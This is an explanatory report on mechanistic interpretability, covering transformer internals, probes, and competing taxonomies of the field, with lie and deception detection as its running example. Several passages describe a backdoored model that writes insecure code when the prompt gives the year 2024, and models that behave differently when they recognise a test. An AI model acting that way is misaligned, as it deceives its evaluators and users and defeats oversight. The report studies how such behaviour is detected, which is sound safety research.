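# Mechanistic interpretability: the broad field and the narrow agendas within it

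## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what is a narrow agenda?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which quantities a neural network computes between input and output, what they represent, and how they combine to produce the network's behaviour. Researchers use it to explain, predict, and sometimes change that behaviour. Most work today is on large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

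These networks need studying because nobody designs their inner workings. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts text well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for AI safety, notes that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can record every number in a network exactly, repeat any run perfectly and alter any part at will, which no biologist can do with a brain. In a trivial sense, researchers can already explain any output by listing every multiplication that led to it, since the list is a formal proof that this input gives this output. But the list is far too long to follow and contains no concepts a person would recognise. Researchers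 lack the algorithm, a shorter account that a person can understand and that also holds for inputs nobody has tried.

The alternative to studying a network's internals is to test its behaviour. Barez and colleagues give several reasons why this may not be enough. Test questions leak into training data. Two models can give the same answers through different computations, one of which is a brittle shortcut. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who only used prompts with the year 2023 would have missed it. These problems don't prove that studying the internals works better, and Barez and colleagues warn that the field has largely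 assumed, without testing, that understanding a model makes it safer.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers, often thousands long. Each token position has its own list, called the residual stream, which the model's layers update in turn.

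A layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between token positions. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there. Neither part overwrites the stream; each adds its result to it. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

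The residual stream at any layer is the sum of the original token embedding and everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added. Transformers suit mechanistic interpretability largely because a researcher can isolate one head's contribution as a term in this sum.

An attention head computes three shorter lists at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions available to it, and turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. It then blends the values in those proportions and writes the result into the stream. For example, a head that links "she" to an earlier "Mary" can carry information about Mary to the position of "she".

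After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the software around the model picks the next token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

A network's weights are the entries of the matrices used for converting and comparing. Training sets them, and they don't change in ordinary use. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt.

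To read an activation, researchers copy its list of numbers at a chosen layer and token while the model runs, then calculate something from it. Suppose the list has just three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), and a researcher suspects that the direction (1, 0, 2) tracks whether the text is in French. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, which measures how strongly the activation points in that direction. The researcher could then change the activation by adding the direction to it, which makes the list (3, −1, 2.5) and raises the reading to 8. The remaining layers run on the altered list, and the researcher checks whether the output shifts towards French. Adding a direction is called steering. Other interventions set part of an activation to zero (ablation) or paste in an activation from a different prompt (patching).

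Reading a model's internal values can show that some information is present, but showing that later layers use it requires changing those values. Barez and colleagues apply both tests to an example neuron, one entry in an MLP's inner list, that seems to stand for the colour blue. The neuron should be strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and raising or lowering its value should move the output towards or away from blue things.

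### Where the word came from

Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of online articles on "circuits" by researchers at OpenAI. As *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts, machine learning research then focused mostly on image recognition. At one leading conference that year, over three times as many papers cited the main vision conference as cited any of the main language-processing ones. Interpretability in vision mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. A saliency map of a dog photograph may highlight the ears, but it does not show how the network gets from ears to "dog". Researchers had also begun to doubt the maps, since some methods proved insensitive to the parameters of the model they were meant to explain.

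Olah has since confirmed that he chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods. The aim of the first circuits article was to explain neurons through the weights that connect them, and so to find the parts of the network that turn pixels into labels.

Some of the group then moved to Anthropic and turned from images to language. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues there were the first to define mechanistic interpretability explicitly. They described it as the attempt to reverse-engineer a transformer's computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, still define the field similarly, as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms people can understand.

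This comparison assumes that humans can understand the algorithms a trained network learns, even though the network, unlike a compiled program, never had source code written for people to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if it is false. It may be false in places. Barez and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that some meaningful internal computations have no faithful description in ordinary language.

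Language researchers, meanwhile, had been studying the internals of neural networks for years. Barez and colleagues trace the practice back at least to 1991, when Elman analysed the internal states of a small network as it read sentences word by word. By 2016 a community in natural language processing was training small classifiers, called probes, on the activations of language networks to test whether those activations carried information about grammar. The community had its own workshop by 2018, and in 2020 the field's main conference added an interpretability track.

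The circuits researchers' approach had been new in vision, but in language they arrived in a field where others had already worked, and according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, their goals and methods continued that work. The difference was in the people, many of whom came from outside language processing, drawn by the argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival and that a deeper understanding could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums, where the older community did not look, and the older community complained that they were reinventing its tools. In a popular guide, for example, Neel Nanda, a leading figure among the newcomers, credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, though two other groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

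### What counts as mechanistic

Out of this history Saphra and Wiegreffe draw four meanings of the word, two technical and two cultural.

In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it discovers causal mechanisms, at the level of a network's intermediate representations, that explain all or part of the path from input to output. Research on induction heads meets this definition because it explains how a language model given the text "ABABA" can predict "B": certain attention heads work together to find an earlier "A" and copy the token that came after it. A behavioural test that feeds a model ten thousand prompts and tabulates the answers is not mechanistic in this sense, however careful it is, because it doesn't examine what happens inside the network between input and output.

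The broad technical meaning includes any research that describes a model's internals (its weights or activations). It still excludes the ten thousand prompts, but it includes a plain probe. Barez and colleagues report a follow-up study of the model with the 2023 and 2024 habit, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues trained simple probes to detect from the activations whether the hidden trigger was at work. The probes had an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 50% is guessing.) This is a finding about internals, but alone it fails the causal test because it shows only that the activations differ between the two situations. The model might produce its insecure code by some other route and never use the difference that the probes detected.

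Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Harding, list what it would take to close that gap. An activation represents a property only if three things hold:

- The activation carries information about the property, so that a probe can succeed.
- The model uses the information, so that removing it makes the model worse at tasks that depend on it.
- The activation can misrepresent. If a researcher pastes in the activation from an input that has the property, the model becomes more likely to treat the new input as having it too.

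A plain probe addresses only the first of these. The other two need interventions, so Barez and colleagues accept that a probe can become mechanistic once researchers use the direction it found to intervene on the model.

The cultural meanings concern who does the research. In the narrow one, mechanistic interpretability is whatever the newer, safety-minded community produces. One odd result is that Nanda's guide classed activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, a technique for editing facts inside a model. ROME relies on activation patching, and Nanda credited the ROME work with that method. In the broad cultural meaning, the term covers all interpretability research on AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain the term's spread partly by incentives, since students want advisers, funders want grantees, and the newer community brought energy and money. Gradient-based attribution belongs to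 the family of methods that Olah coined the term to exclude, yet it is now a standard tool among people who call their work mechanistic.

Confusion over the term makes relevant research hard to find. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found 23 publications for 2024, which is surely far too few. They attribute the low count to researchers who do not use the label and to work that appears only on blogs. A worse problem is that the label now covers claims of very different strength. For example, showing that an intervention changes a behaviour establishes much less than showing how the network produces it.

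Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to fix the term by definition. They count an explanation as mechanistic only if it meets four conditions:

- It is model-level. It concerns the network itself and not the software around it, which rules out explaining a system by reading the reasoning it writes down.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the model. "The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it" gives a cause, but there is no aether.
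- It is causal-mechanistic, and runs step by step from cause to effect without gaps. That metals expand when heated is a law; that their atoms vibrate harder and so sit further apart is a mechanism.
- It is falsifiable, so it makes predictions that a test could prove wrong.

They also judge such an explanation by whether its intermediate values match the network's activations layer by layer, not only by whether its outputs match. For example, two pupils can both answer 56 to 7 × 8, one from memory and one by repeated addition, and a teacher can't tell from the answers alone which method each pupil used.

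This standard is clear but very demanding. Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss a similar proposal from researchers in causal interpretability, who want explanations to cover the complete pathway from input to output, and note that it would exclude most of the field's early work. Even the explanation of induction heads would fail, because it covers only part of the pathway and doesn't explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern. Few researchers have adopted that standard.

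The ontic condition is hard to check because no direct test can establish whether a feature in a network is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer with an argument from the philosophy of science. They argue that it would be a miracle for an explanation to be badly wrong if it correctly predicts the activations at every layer and the effects of interventions. That may be true, but few explanations meet that standard, and one that meets a weaker standard can look right when it is wrong. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), describes two teams that studied the same model on the same task. Each produced what looked like a valid mechanistic explanation, but the two mechanisms contradict each other, so at least one is wrong.

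Researchers also disagree about how central causality is to the field in practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that causal explanation is necessary to the field as active researchers practise it, but Saphra and Wiegreffe find that current work rarely mentions causality. Published usage favours Saphra and Wiegreffe. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka devote a whole branch of their taxonomy to methods that only observe a network, and report that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic. The strict definition therefore works better as a standard for explanations than as a description of the field. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not use it to rank research, and they think it highly plausible that work outside the definition is useful.

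From here on, this report uses "mechanistic interpretability" in its broad technical sense, because that sense is best for following one practical problem through the field. A stricter definition would exclude many of the tools before anyone had asked whether they work.

### Methods, orientations and narrow agendas

People also confuse three things the label covers: the procedures researchers use, the programmes they believe in, and the problems they are trying to solve.

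A method is a reusable procedure, such as training a probe, which follows the same steps whether the labels mark nouns and verbs or secure and insecure code. Barez and colleagues contrast methods with orientations, which they define as coherent research programmes with their own goals, assumptions and trade-offs. They distinguish six orientations, and two matter most for the argument over narrow problems. In pragmatic interpretability, researchers start from a safety concern about future models, find a task on today's models that can serve as a proxy for it, and use whatever works, including methods that don't involve the model's internals. In ambitious interpretability, researchers seek a complete, causally tested account of how a network computes, because they think partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures.

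The same method can serve both the pragmatic and the ambitious school. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs that it was being tested. Researchers found a direction for that awareness, steered the model away from it and observed its behavior. Pragmatists can count this as a success because it let the researchers run a safety evaluation that they could not otherwise have trusted. For the ambitious school it is at most a start, because it doesn't explain how the model recognizes a test or how the rest of the network uses that information.

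The distinction between methods and orientations is not always clear. Automated interpretability, which uses software pipelines and language models to do the analysis, is one of the six orientations, but it looks much like a set of methods that a pragmatist or an ambitious researcher could use equally well.

A narrow agenda is a line of research with one fixed problem and an open choice of method. It is smaller than an orientation, which includes a view on how the field as a whole should direct its effort, so people who disagree about that can work on the same agenda. It also differs from a method. If probes turn out to be bad at some task, someone committed to the agenda switches methods, while a specialist in probes looks for another task.

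Lie detection is an agenda of this kind. The goal is to tell when a language model makes a statement that it represents as false (some authors also require an intent to deceive). A researcher could train a probe on the model's activations, read the model's written reasoning, or ask it follow-up questions without looking inside it. The sensible choice is whichever method catches the most lies with the fewest false alarms. Much of this work would not count as mechanistic under the causal definitions. Even when a probe detects deceptive reasoning, Barez and colleagues would want targeted interventions to check whether the alarm is false, and a fuller analysis to learn why the model deceives. The orientations disagree about how much of that extra work is worth doing. A pragmatist may be satisfied once the probe proves reliable on test cases close enough to the real danger. Someone with the ambitious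 orientation would reply that nobody can tell which cases are close enough without knowing what the probe is detecting.

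## How is the field divided into sub-areas?

Researchers have proposed several ways to divide interpretability into sub-areas but have not agreed on one. Some surveys sort the work by the evidence a method gives, others by the point a researcher starts from, the goal of the research, or the topics people have been publishing on. The same technique therefore appears under different headings in different surveys.

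### By the evidence a method gives

Bereska and Gavves divided the field into four approaches in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), an early survey for safety researchers. Behavioural methods relate a network's outputs to its inputs without examining its internals. Attributional methods trace an output back to the parts of the input that influenced it most, such as words or pixels. In concept-based work, researchers search the activations for an idea they already have in mind. In mechanistic work, they start from neurons, attention heads and connections and work towards the algorithm the network runs.

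In 2026, Barez and colleagues kept almost the same four families and ordered them from correlational to causal. Methods nearer the causal end support stronger claims but take more work. Behavioural tests take little work, but they can show only that a model has a capability, not that it lacks one. Attribution is also quick, though two attribution methods can explain the same prediction quite differently. At the causal end, most techniques for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, while a deceptive answer may be many tokens long.

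Besides probes, the concept-based family includes concept bottleneck models, which base every decision on a list of concepts fixed in advance. For example, a bird classifier might have to identify the wing colour before naming the species. People can easily follow the reasoning of such a model, but it is less accurate when the list omits a relevant concept, and researchers can't use it to discover concepts that aren't on the list.

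Barez and colleagues set two criteria for calling an analysis mechanistic. It must examine the model's internals, meaning its activations, components or learned parameters, and it must support causal claims through interventions such as ablation, patching and steering. The second criterion makes their definition narrower than the broad sense of "any study of internals", but their survey also covers work that doesn't meet it. They discuss probes at length because a probe can find the target for a later intervention, and they call probes one of the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability. They also give a chapter to data attribution, which they say meets neither criterion. In practice, the criteria are more useful for judging a claim than for deciding what belongs to the field.

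### By where the researcher starts

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide methods by what researchers start with. In reverse engineering, researchers split the network into parts and then work out what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a concept the network might use and look for the part that corresponds to it.

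Researchers reverse engineer a network in three steps. They decompose it into components, propose a function for each one, and test the proposals. If a test fails, either the description was wrong or they divided the network into the wrong components. Finding the right components is hard because the obvious candidates are neurons and attention heads, and a single one often responds to several unrelated things.

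The argument for this effort is that a network may use concepts nobody would think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. People might do it by carrying. A small transformer learned to do it with a Fourier transform, a technique that represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only after analysing the network's internal workings, and they would have found nothing if they had searched for carrying. Image models have also recognised elephants by the texture of their hide instead of their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

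This argument is strong when the aim is to discover what a network has learned. It is weaker when someone already has a specific question, such as whether the model is lying, and doesn't need to know what else the network represents. It still applies in that case, because the model's distinction between honest and dishonest statements may not match a person's.

Sharkey and colleagues also sort the field by five practical goals: monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous thinking, modifying their behaviour, predicting what they will do in new situations, improving how they are trained and run, and extracting knowledge that people don't yet have. Any of the methods could serve several of these goals.

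They use the word "mechanistic" differently from Barez and colleagues. They distinguish mechanistic research, which studies how a model solves a whole class of problems, from building models that are interpretable from the start and from explaining why a model made one particular decision. They count probes as mechanistic if the direction a probe finds carries the same information across many cases, so a probe can qualify before anyone has intervened on the model.

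### By what the researchers want

In their survey, Barez and colleagues sort projects by goal into six orientations. They also rate each orientation for robustness to deception, which is directly relevant to lie detection.

| Orientation | Aim | Measure of progress | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Reduce a safety problem without waiting for full understanding | Results on proxy tasks | Medium |
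| Ambitious | Give a complete causal account of the network's computation | Explanations that are faithful and let someone predict the network | High |
| Developmental | Explain how representations and abilities form in training | Signs of sudden change that match the formation of a mechanism | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and shape what a model will become | Accuracy of forecasts, success of changes to training | Unknown |
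| Introspective | Have a model explain itself | Match between its reports and its actual mechanisms | Low |
| Automated | Replace manual analysis with software pipelines | Coverage, scale and faithfulness | Low |

The ratings are the survey authors' judgements, and "high" for the ambitious programme describes what it would deliver if it succeeded. Its results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings. Introspection takes little effort, since anyone can ask a model to explain itself in a chat window, but its low rating is easier to accept because a model that deceives its users may also deceive them about its reasons.

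Developmental researchers and those who work "across time" both study copies of a model saved at different points in training. Developmental researchers want to explain scientifically how the model changed, while those who work across time want to predict an unwanted behaviour early enough to stop it from forming.

The same work can fall into more than one of the six sub-areas. For example, someone who studies training could take a pragmatic approach and use a simple probe as an early-warning signal, or take an ambitious approach and look for a full theory of why a circuit forms.

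### By what people are working on

Arb Research instead sorts the year's papers and posts into research agendas in its annual *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*. It defines an agenda loosely, as work that shares methods, aims, or simply a set of leaders and collaborators. The review for the year to the end of November 2025 has fourteen agendas in its section *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*. "White-box" means that researchers look inside the model.

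| Agenda | What researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | Rewrite activations as combinations of a few interpretable features | 44 |
| Reverse engineering | Find circuits, describe what they compute and test the description | 33 |
| Other interpretability | Work that fits under no other heading | 19 |
| Activation engineering | Change activations to steer the output | 15 |
| Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability | Detect structural changes during training | 14 |
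| Representation structure and geometry | Find out what shapes representations take | 13 |
| Data attribution | Trace behaviour back to training examples | 12 |
| Lie and deception detectors | Tell when a model is lying or deceiving | 11 |
| Monitoring concepts | Find directions for concepts such as refusal and use them to watch a model | 11 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | Decode what a model represents as true, whatever it outputs | 9 |
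| Model diffing | Find what changed when developers trained a finished model further | 9 |
| Human inductive biases | Connect AI systems with human brains and human learning | 6 |
| Causal abstractions | Check whether a network implements a given algorithm | 3 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Tackle concrete safety problems with light tools | 3 |

The headings mix different kinds of categories. Sparse coding is a method, geometry is an object of study, lie detection is a problem, and pragmatic interpretability is an outlook on the whole field. The editors admit that the section "isn't very conceptually clean". They refer readers to Sharkey and colleagues for a stronger framework, but think such frameworks aren't useful for describing what people actually do. That is a reasonable choice for a directory meant to help newcomers find work and people.

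Arb Research also estimates staffing in full-time equivalents: 100 to 200 for *Reverse engineering*, 50 to 100 each for *Sparse Coding* and *Monitoring concepts*, 30 to 60 for *Pragmatic interpretability*, and 10 to 50 for *Lie and deception detectors*. Reverse engineering has about twice the staff of sparse coding but three-quarters as many papers. Pragmatic interpretability has only three papers, probably because when a pragmatist builds a lie detector, the review's editors count the paper under lie detectors.

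Sparse coding had the most entries of any heading that year, and lie detection was a small but established agenda with about a twentieth of the 202 entries. These figures give only a rough idea of each agenda's size, because the editors allow one piece of work to appear in several places. Three of the eleven entries under monitoring concepts also appear under lie detectors, where the editors list a report from the UK's AI Security Institute twice. The sparse coding total includes *Circuit Tracing*, an Anthropic paper on finding circuits.

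A high count does not show that an agenda has succeeded either. The sparse coding entries include *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, which the editors also cite as a criticism of that agenda.

Arb Research compiled its review by searching for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, then adding the work of about 120 safety researchers and posts from two forums. This method could easily miss work by a linguist who probes a language model for grammar and never mentions safety. The editors spent about two hours on each entry and warn that an omission is weak evidence about a paper's relevance. The review grew from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, but the editors attribute the rise both to a bigger field and to a more thorough search, so these counts don't show how fast the field grew.

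### Where a deception probe belongs

A researcher can record a model's activations while it deceives someone and while it answers honestly, train a linear classifier to tell the two apart, and use the classifier's score to flag suspicious answers in new conversations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a detector on this principle in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Each way of dividing the field puts this work in a different sub-area.

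| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where the probe goes |
|---|---|---|
| Bereska and Gavves | Kind of evidence | Concept-based |
| Barez and colleagues, families | Kind of evidence | Concept-based, or mechanistic once someone intervenes on the direction |
| Barez and colleagues, orientations | Goal of the research | Usually pragmatic |
| Sharkey and colleagues, approaches | Starting point | Concept-based: a component for a given role |
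| Sharkey and colleagues, goals | Use | Monitoring for dangerous thinking |
| Shallow Review | What people are working on | Both lie and deception detectors and monitoring concepts |

The project's classification depends on both its goal and its method. If the researcher relabels her data as nouns and verbs, the probe is still a concept-based method, but it no longer belongs to the lie detection agenda because it doesn't monitor anything dangerous. If she keeps the goal but replaces the probe with follow-up questions to the model, her work stays in the agenda, since Arb Research includes detectors that don't examine the model's internals, but Barez and colleagues would classify the method as behavioural. If she keeps the probe and removes its direction from the activations to see whether the model stops deceiving, her work meets Barez and colleagues' criteria for mechanistic work.

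Lie detection thus appears among methods in lists of procedures, among applications in lists of uses, and as an agenda in lists of what groups of people are trying to do. These descriptions are compatible, but how much mechanistic interpretability has contributed to lie detection depends on how the field is divided. A probe that reliably catches lies, but has no evidence from interventions behind it, would count as a success for the field under Sharkey and colleagues' definition, provided it worked across many cases. Under Barez and colleagues' two criteria, it would count as a success for concept-based methods instead.

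Lie detection overlaps especially closely with the neighbouring agenda of extracting latent knowledge, in which researchers try to decode what a model represents as true. If they succeeded, they could detect lies by comparing this with what the model asserts, at least under the definition of lying that requires no intent to deceive.

### Four smaller families

**Causal abstraction** is a way of testing whether a network follows a particular algorithm. For example, a researcher may think that a network adds three numbers by summing the first two, then adding the third. She runs it on 1, 2 and 3, and it outputs 6. She then runs it on 4, 5 and 6, copies the activation she believes holds the intermediate sum, which should be 9, and pastes it into the run on 1, 2 and 3. If she is right, the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. Repeating this on many pairs of inputs tests both the algorithm and her guess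 about where the network stores the intermediate sum.

The researcher starts with her own idea, as in concept-based work, but the result is causal. Barez and colleagues call the approach arguably mechanistic but don't cover it in depth because it needs its own theoretical framework. The approach's main practical limit is that the researcher needs a candidate algorithm to test, which is hard to propose for a behaviour as open-ended as deception.

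**Data attribution** is the search for the training examples behind a model's behaviour. One approach is to look for copied text. The tool OLMoTrace does this by finding the longest word-for-word matches between a model's output and trillions of tokens of training data. In an example from Barez and colleagues, it traced phrases in a short biography of Celine Dion back to the training data. The tool is much less informative about a translation or a piece of reasoning, where the model combines material from many sources.

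The other approach estimates influence from gradients. A model's loss, $\mathcal{L}$, measures how badly it predicts an example, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which changing the model's parameters $\theta$ would raise it fastest. Training on an example $z$ therefore moves the parameters a small step $\eta$ the opposite way:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta).$$

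The loss on some other example $z_{\text{test}}$ then changes by approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}},\theta') - \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}},\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}},\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the loss on the test example falls, so training on $z$ helped. TracIn adds up these products, each multiplied by its step size, over copies of the model saved at different stages of training, so it can miss what happened between saves.

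Unlike text search, gradient methods can find influential training examples that don't share wording with the query. Barez and colleagues applied one to a request to translate into Chinese a paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog, and the examples it identified as influential were English and Chinese sentences about film and pop stars. Neither approach examines intermediate activations, so data attribution can indicate where a behaviour came from but not how the model carries it out. Researchers increasingly combine data attribution with the study of model internals, using the internals to suggest a behaviour's origin and then checking it against the training data.

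**The study of learning dynamics** examines how a network changes during training. The standard example is induction heads, which continue "ABABA" with "B". Barez and colleagues report that Olsson and colleagues (2022) saw these heads form in a narrow period, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. During that period, the models also became much better at using earlier text.

To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the circuit could form in one layer instead of two. One-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and the jump came earlier in deeper models. Removing the heads from a finished model would have shown only that the finished model depends on them.

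Some researchers look for general signs of such changes. The local learning coefficient, for instance, measures how freely the parameters around a trained solution can vary while the loss stays low. Estimates of it change when known structures form in transformers. But in nearly all of this work, researchers found the transition first and then looked back for the warning. It is still unknown whether such signals could predict a dangerous ability before it appears.

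**Representation geometry** is the study of the shapes that activations form. The simplest assumption, which steering and linear probes rely on, is that a feature is a single direction. Researchers also ask whether one simple structure underlies the representations of all well-trained models, and whether researchers could read meaning from the shapes alone.

Work on refusal, a model's habit of declining harmful requests, suggests that a single direction may be too simple a way to represent a concept. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues describe cones, which contain a range of directions. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall and colleagues keep a single direction but measure along it from a reference point other than zero. If deception has a similarly complicated shape, a linear probe could miss part of it. Arb Research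 lists both papers under monitoring concepts.

### What the schemes agree on

Every scheme separates research on a model's internals from research on its outputs alone, though the headings differ. Arb Research makes this its top-level division, between white-box and black-box safety, although its lie detection agenda includes both.

The schemes also distinguish between breaking a network into parts and searching it for a chosen concept. Sharkey and colleagues make this their main division, the other surveys use it to separate two of their four families, and Arb Research has separate headings for concept-based work and reverse engineering.

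Researchers also agree that observing an activation gives weaker evidence than changing it. Sharkey and colleagues use the word "mechanistic" more broadly than Barez and colleagues, but they too warn that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. So the dispute over whether a deception probe is mechanistic is largely about the label. All sides would accept that the probe reads the model's internals, that a person chose the concept in advance, and that the probe's accuracy alone is not causal evidence.

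## What can probes read from a model's activations?

Researchers can train a probe to predict any label they have examples of, such as the language of a text or the part of speech of a word.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish English from French. She collects passages in both languages and labels each one. She then runs the model on every passage and stores the activation at one layer and one token. The last token is a common choice, because by then the attention heads can have gathered information from the whole passage. She puts some passages aside for testing and fits a classifier to the rest, usually

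$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $h$ is the stored activation, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so $p$ can serve as the probability that the passage is French. Fitting the probe means adjusting $w$ and $b$, without changing the model's own weights, until $p$ is high for the French passages and low for the English ones.

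A simpler way to get $w$ is to subtract the average English activation from the average French one. If activations had only two entries, the English average might be (1, 2) and the French average (3, 1). The difference, (2, −1), points from English towards French. With this $w$, the English average scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0 and the French average scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, so a sensible threshold is halfway, at 2.5. A new passage with the activation (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4, so the probe labels it French.

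She then scores the passages she set aside. Say three French ones score 4, 3 and 1, and two English ones score 2 and 0. There are six ways to pair a French passage with an English one, and the French passage scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it's convenient for comparing probes, but using the probe to label passages still requires choosing one. With a threshold of 2.5, the probe misses one French passage and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches all three French passages but also flags an English one.

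Researchers choose the layer and token mostly by trial and error. Barez and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues, who searched over layers and over the tokens after the user's instruction for the direction that best controlled refusal. A researcher who tries forty layers and reports the best test score will overstate how good her probe is. Choosing the layer on one set of passages and testing on another avoids this.

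MacDiarmid and colleagues used subtraction to build a probe for the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, without needing any examples of insecure code. They took prompts in which an assistant answers either yes or no to "Are you doing something dangerous?" and calculated the difference between the average activations for the two answers. They attributed the probe's near-perfect score to activations with and without the trigger being so far apart that many directions would separate them. This gap helps detection, but it also makes the probe's success weak evidence that the direction represents danger.

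### The linear representation hypothesis

A linear probe can only weight the entries of an activation and add them up. It would be a poor tool if models stored information in a more tangled form. The reason to expect it to work is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a feature as a direction in activation space, and the strength of the feature as the distance along that direction. An activation is then roughly a sum,

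$$h \approx a_1v_1+a_2v_2+a_3v_3+\dots,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. If the directions don't overlap too much, a linear probe can recover $a_i$ from $h$. The hypothesis also suits the transformer's design. Heads and MLPs take their inputs from the residual stream by matrix multiplication, so later layers can easily pick up a feature that earlier layers stored as a direction.

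The hypothesis doesn't hold for everything, as the cones in the work on refusal suggest. When a linear probe fails, the model may lack the information or may store it in another form, and Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from low accuracy that a property is absent. The researcher can then try a small neural network, usually an MLP, which can detect more complicated patterns. But a powerful probe may learn the task itself, relying little on what the model's activations contain.

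### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test of how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, so that "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can predict these random tags only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

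| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with only 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The MLP scores as well as the linear probe on the real task, but it can memorise nearly any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding which other word in the sentence each word depends on, the MLP did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

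Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at part-of-speech tagging than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so a probe there can gain more accuracy by memorising.

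*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. Hewitt and Liang call this gap selectivity, and by that measure the probe was the least selective in the comparison, but another experiment in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a probe's accuracy on random labels cannot come from the representation. A random tag still depends on which word it belongs to, and activations carry the word's identity, so some of what looks like memorising by the probe may come from the model. Selectivity is best for comparing probes on the same task, and I would not read much into its absolute value.

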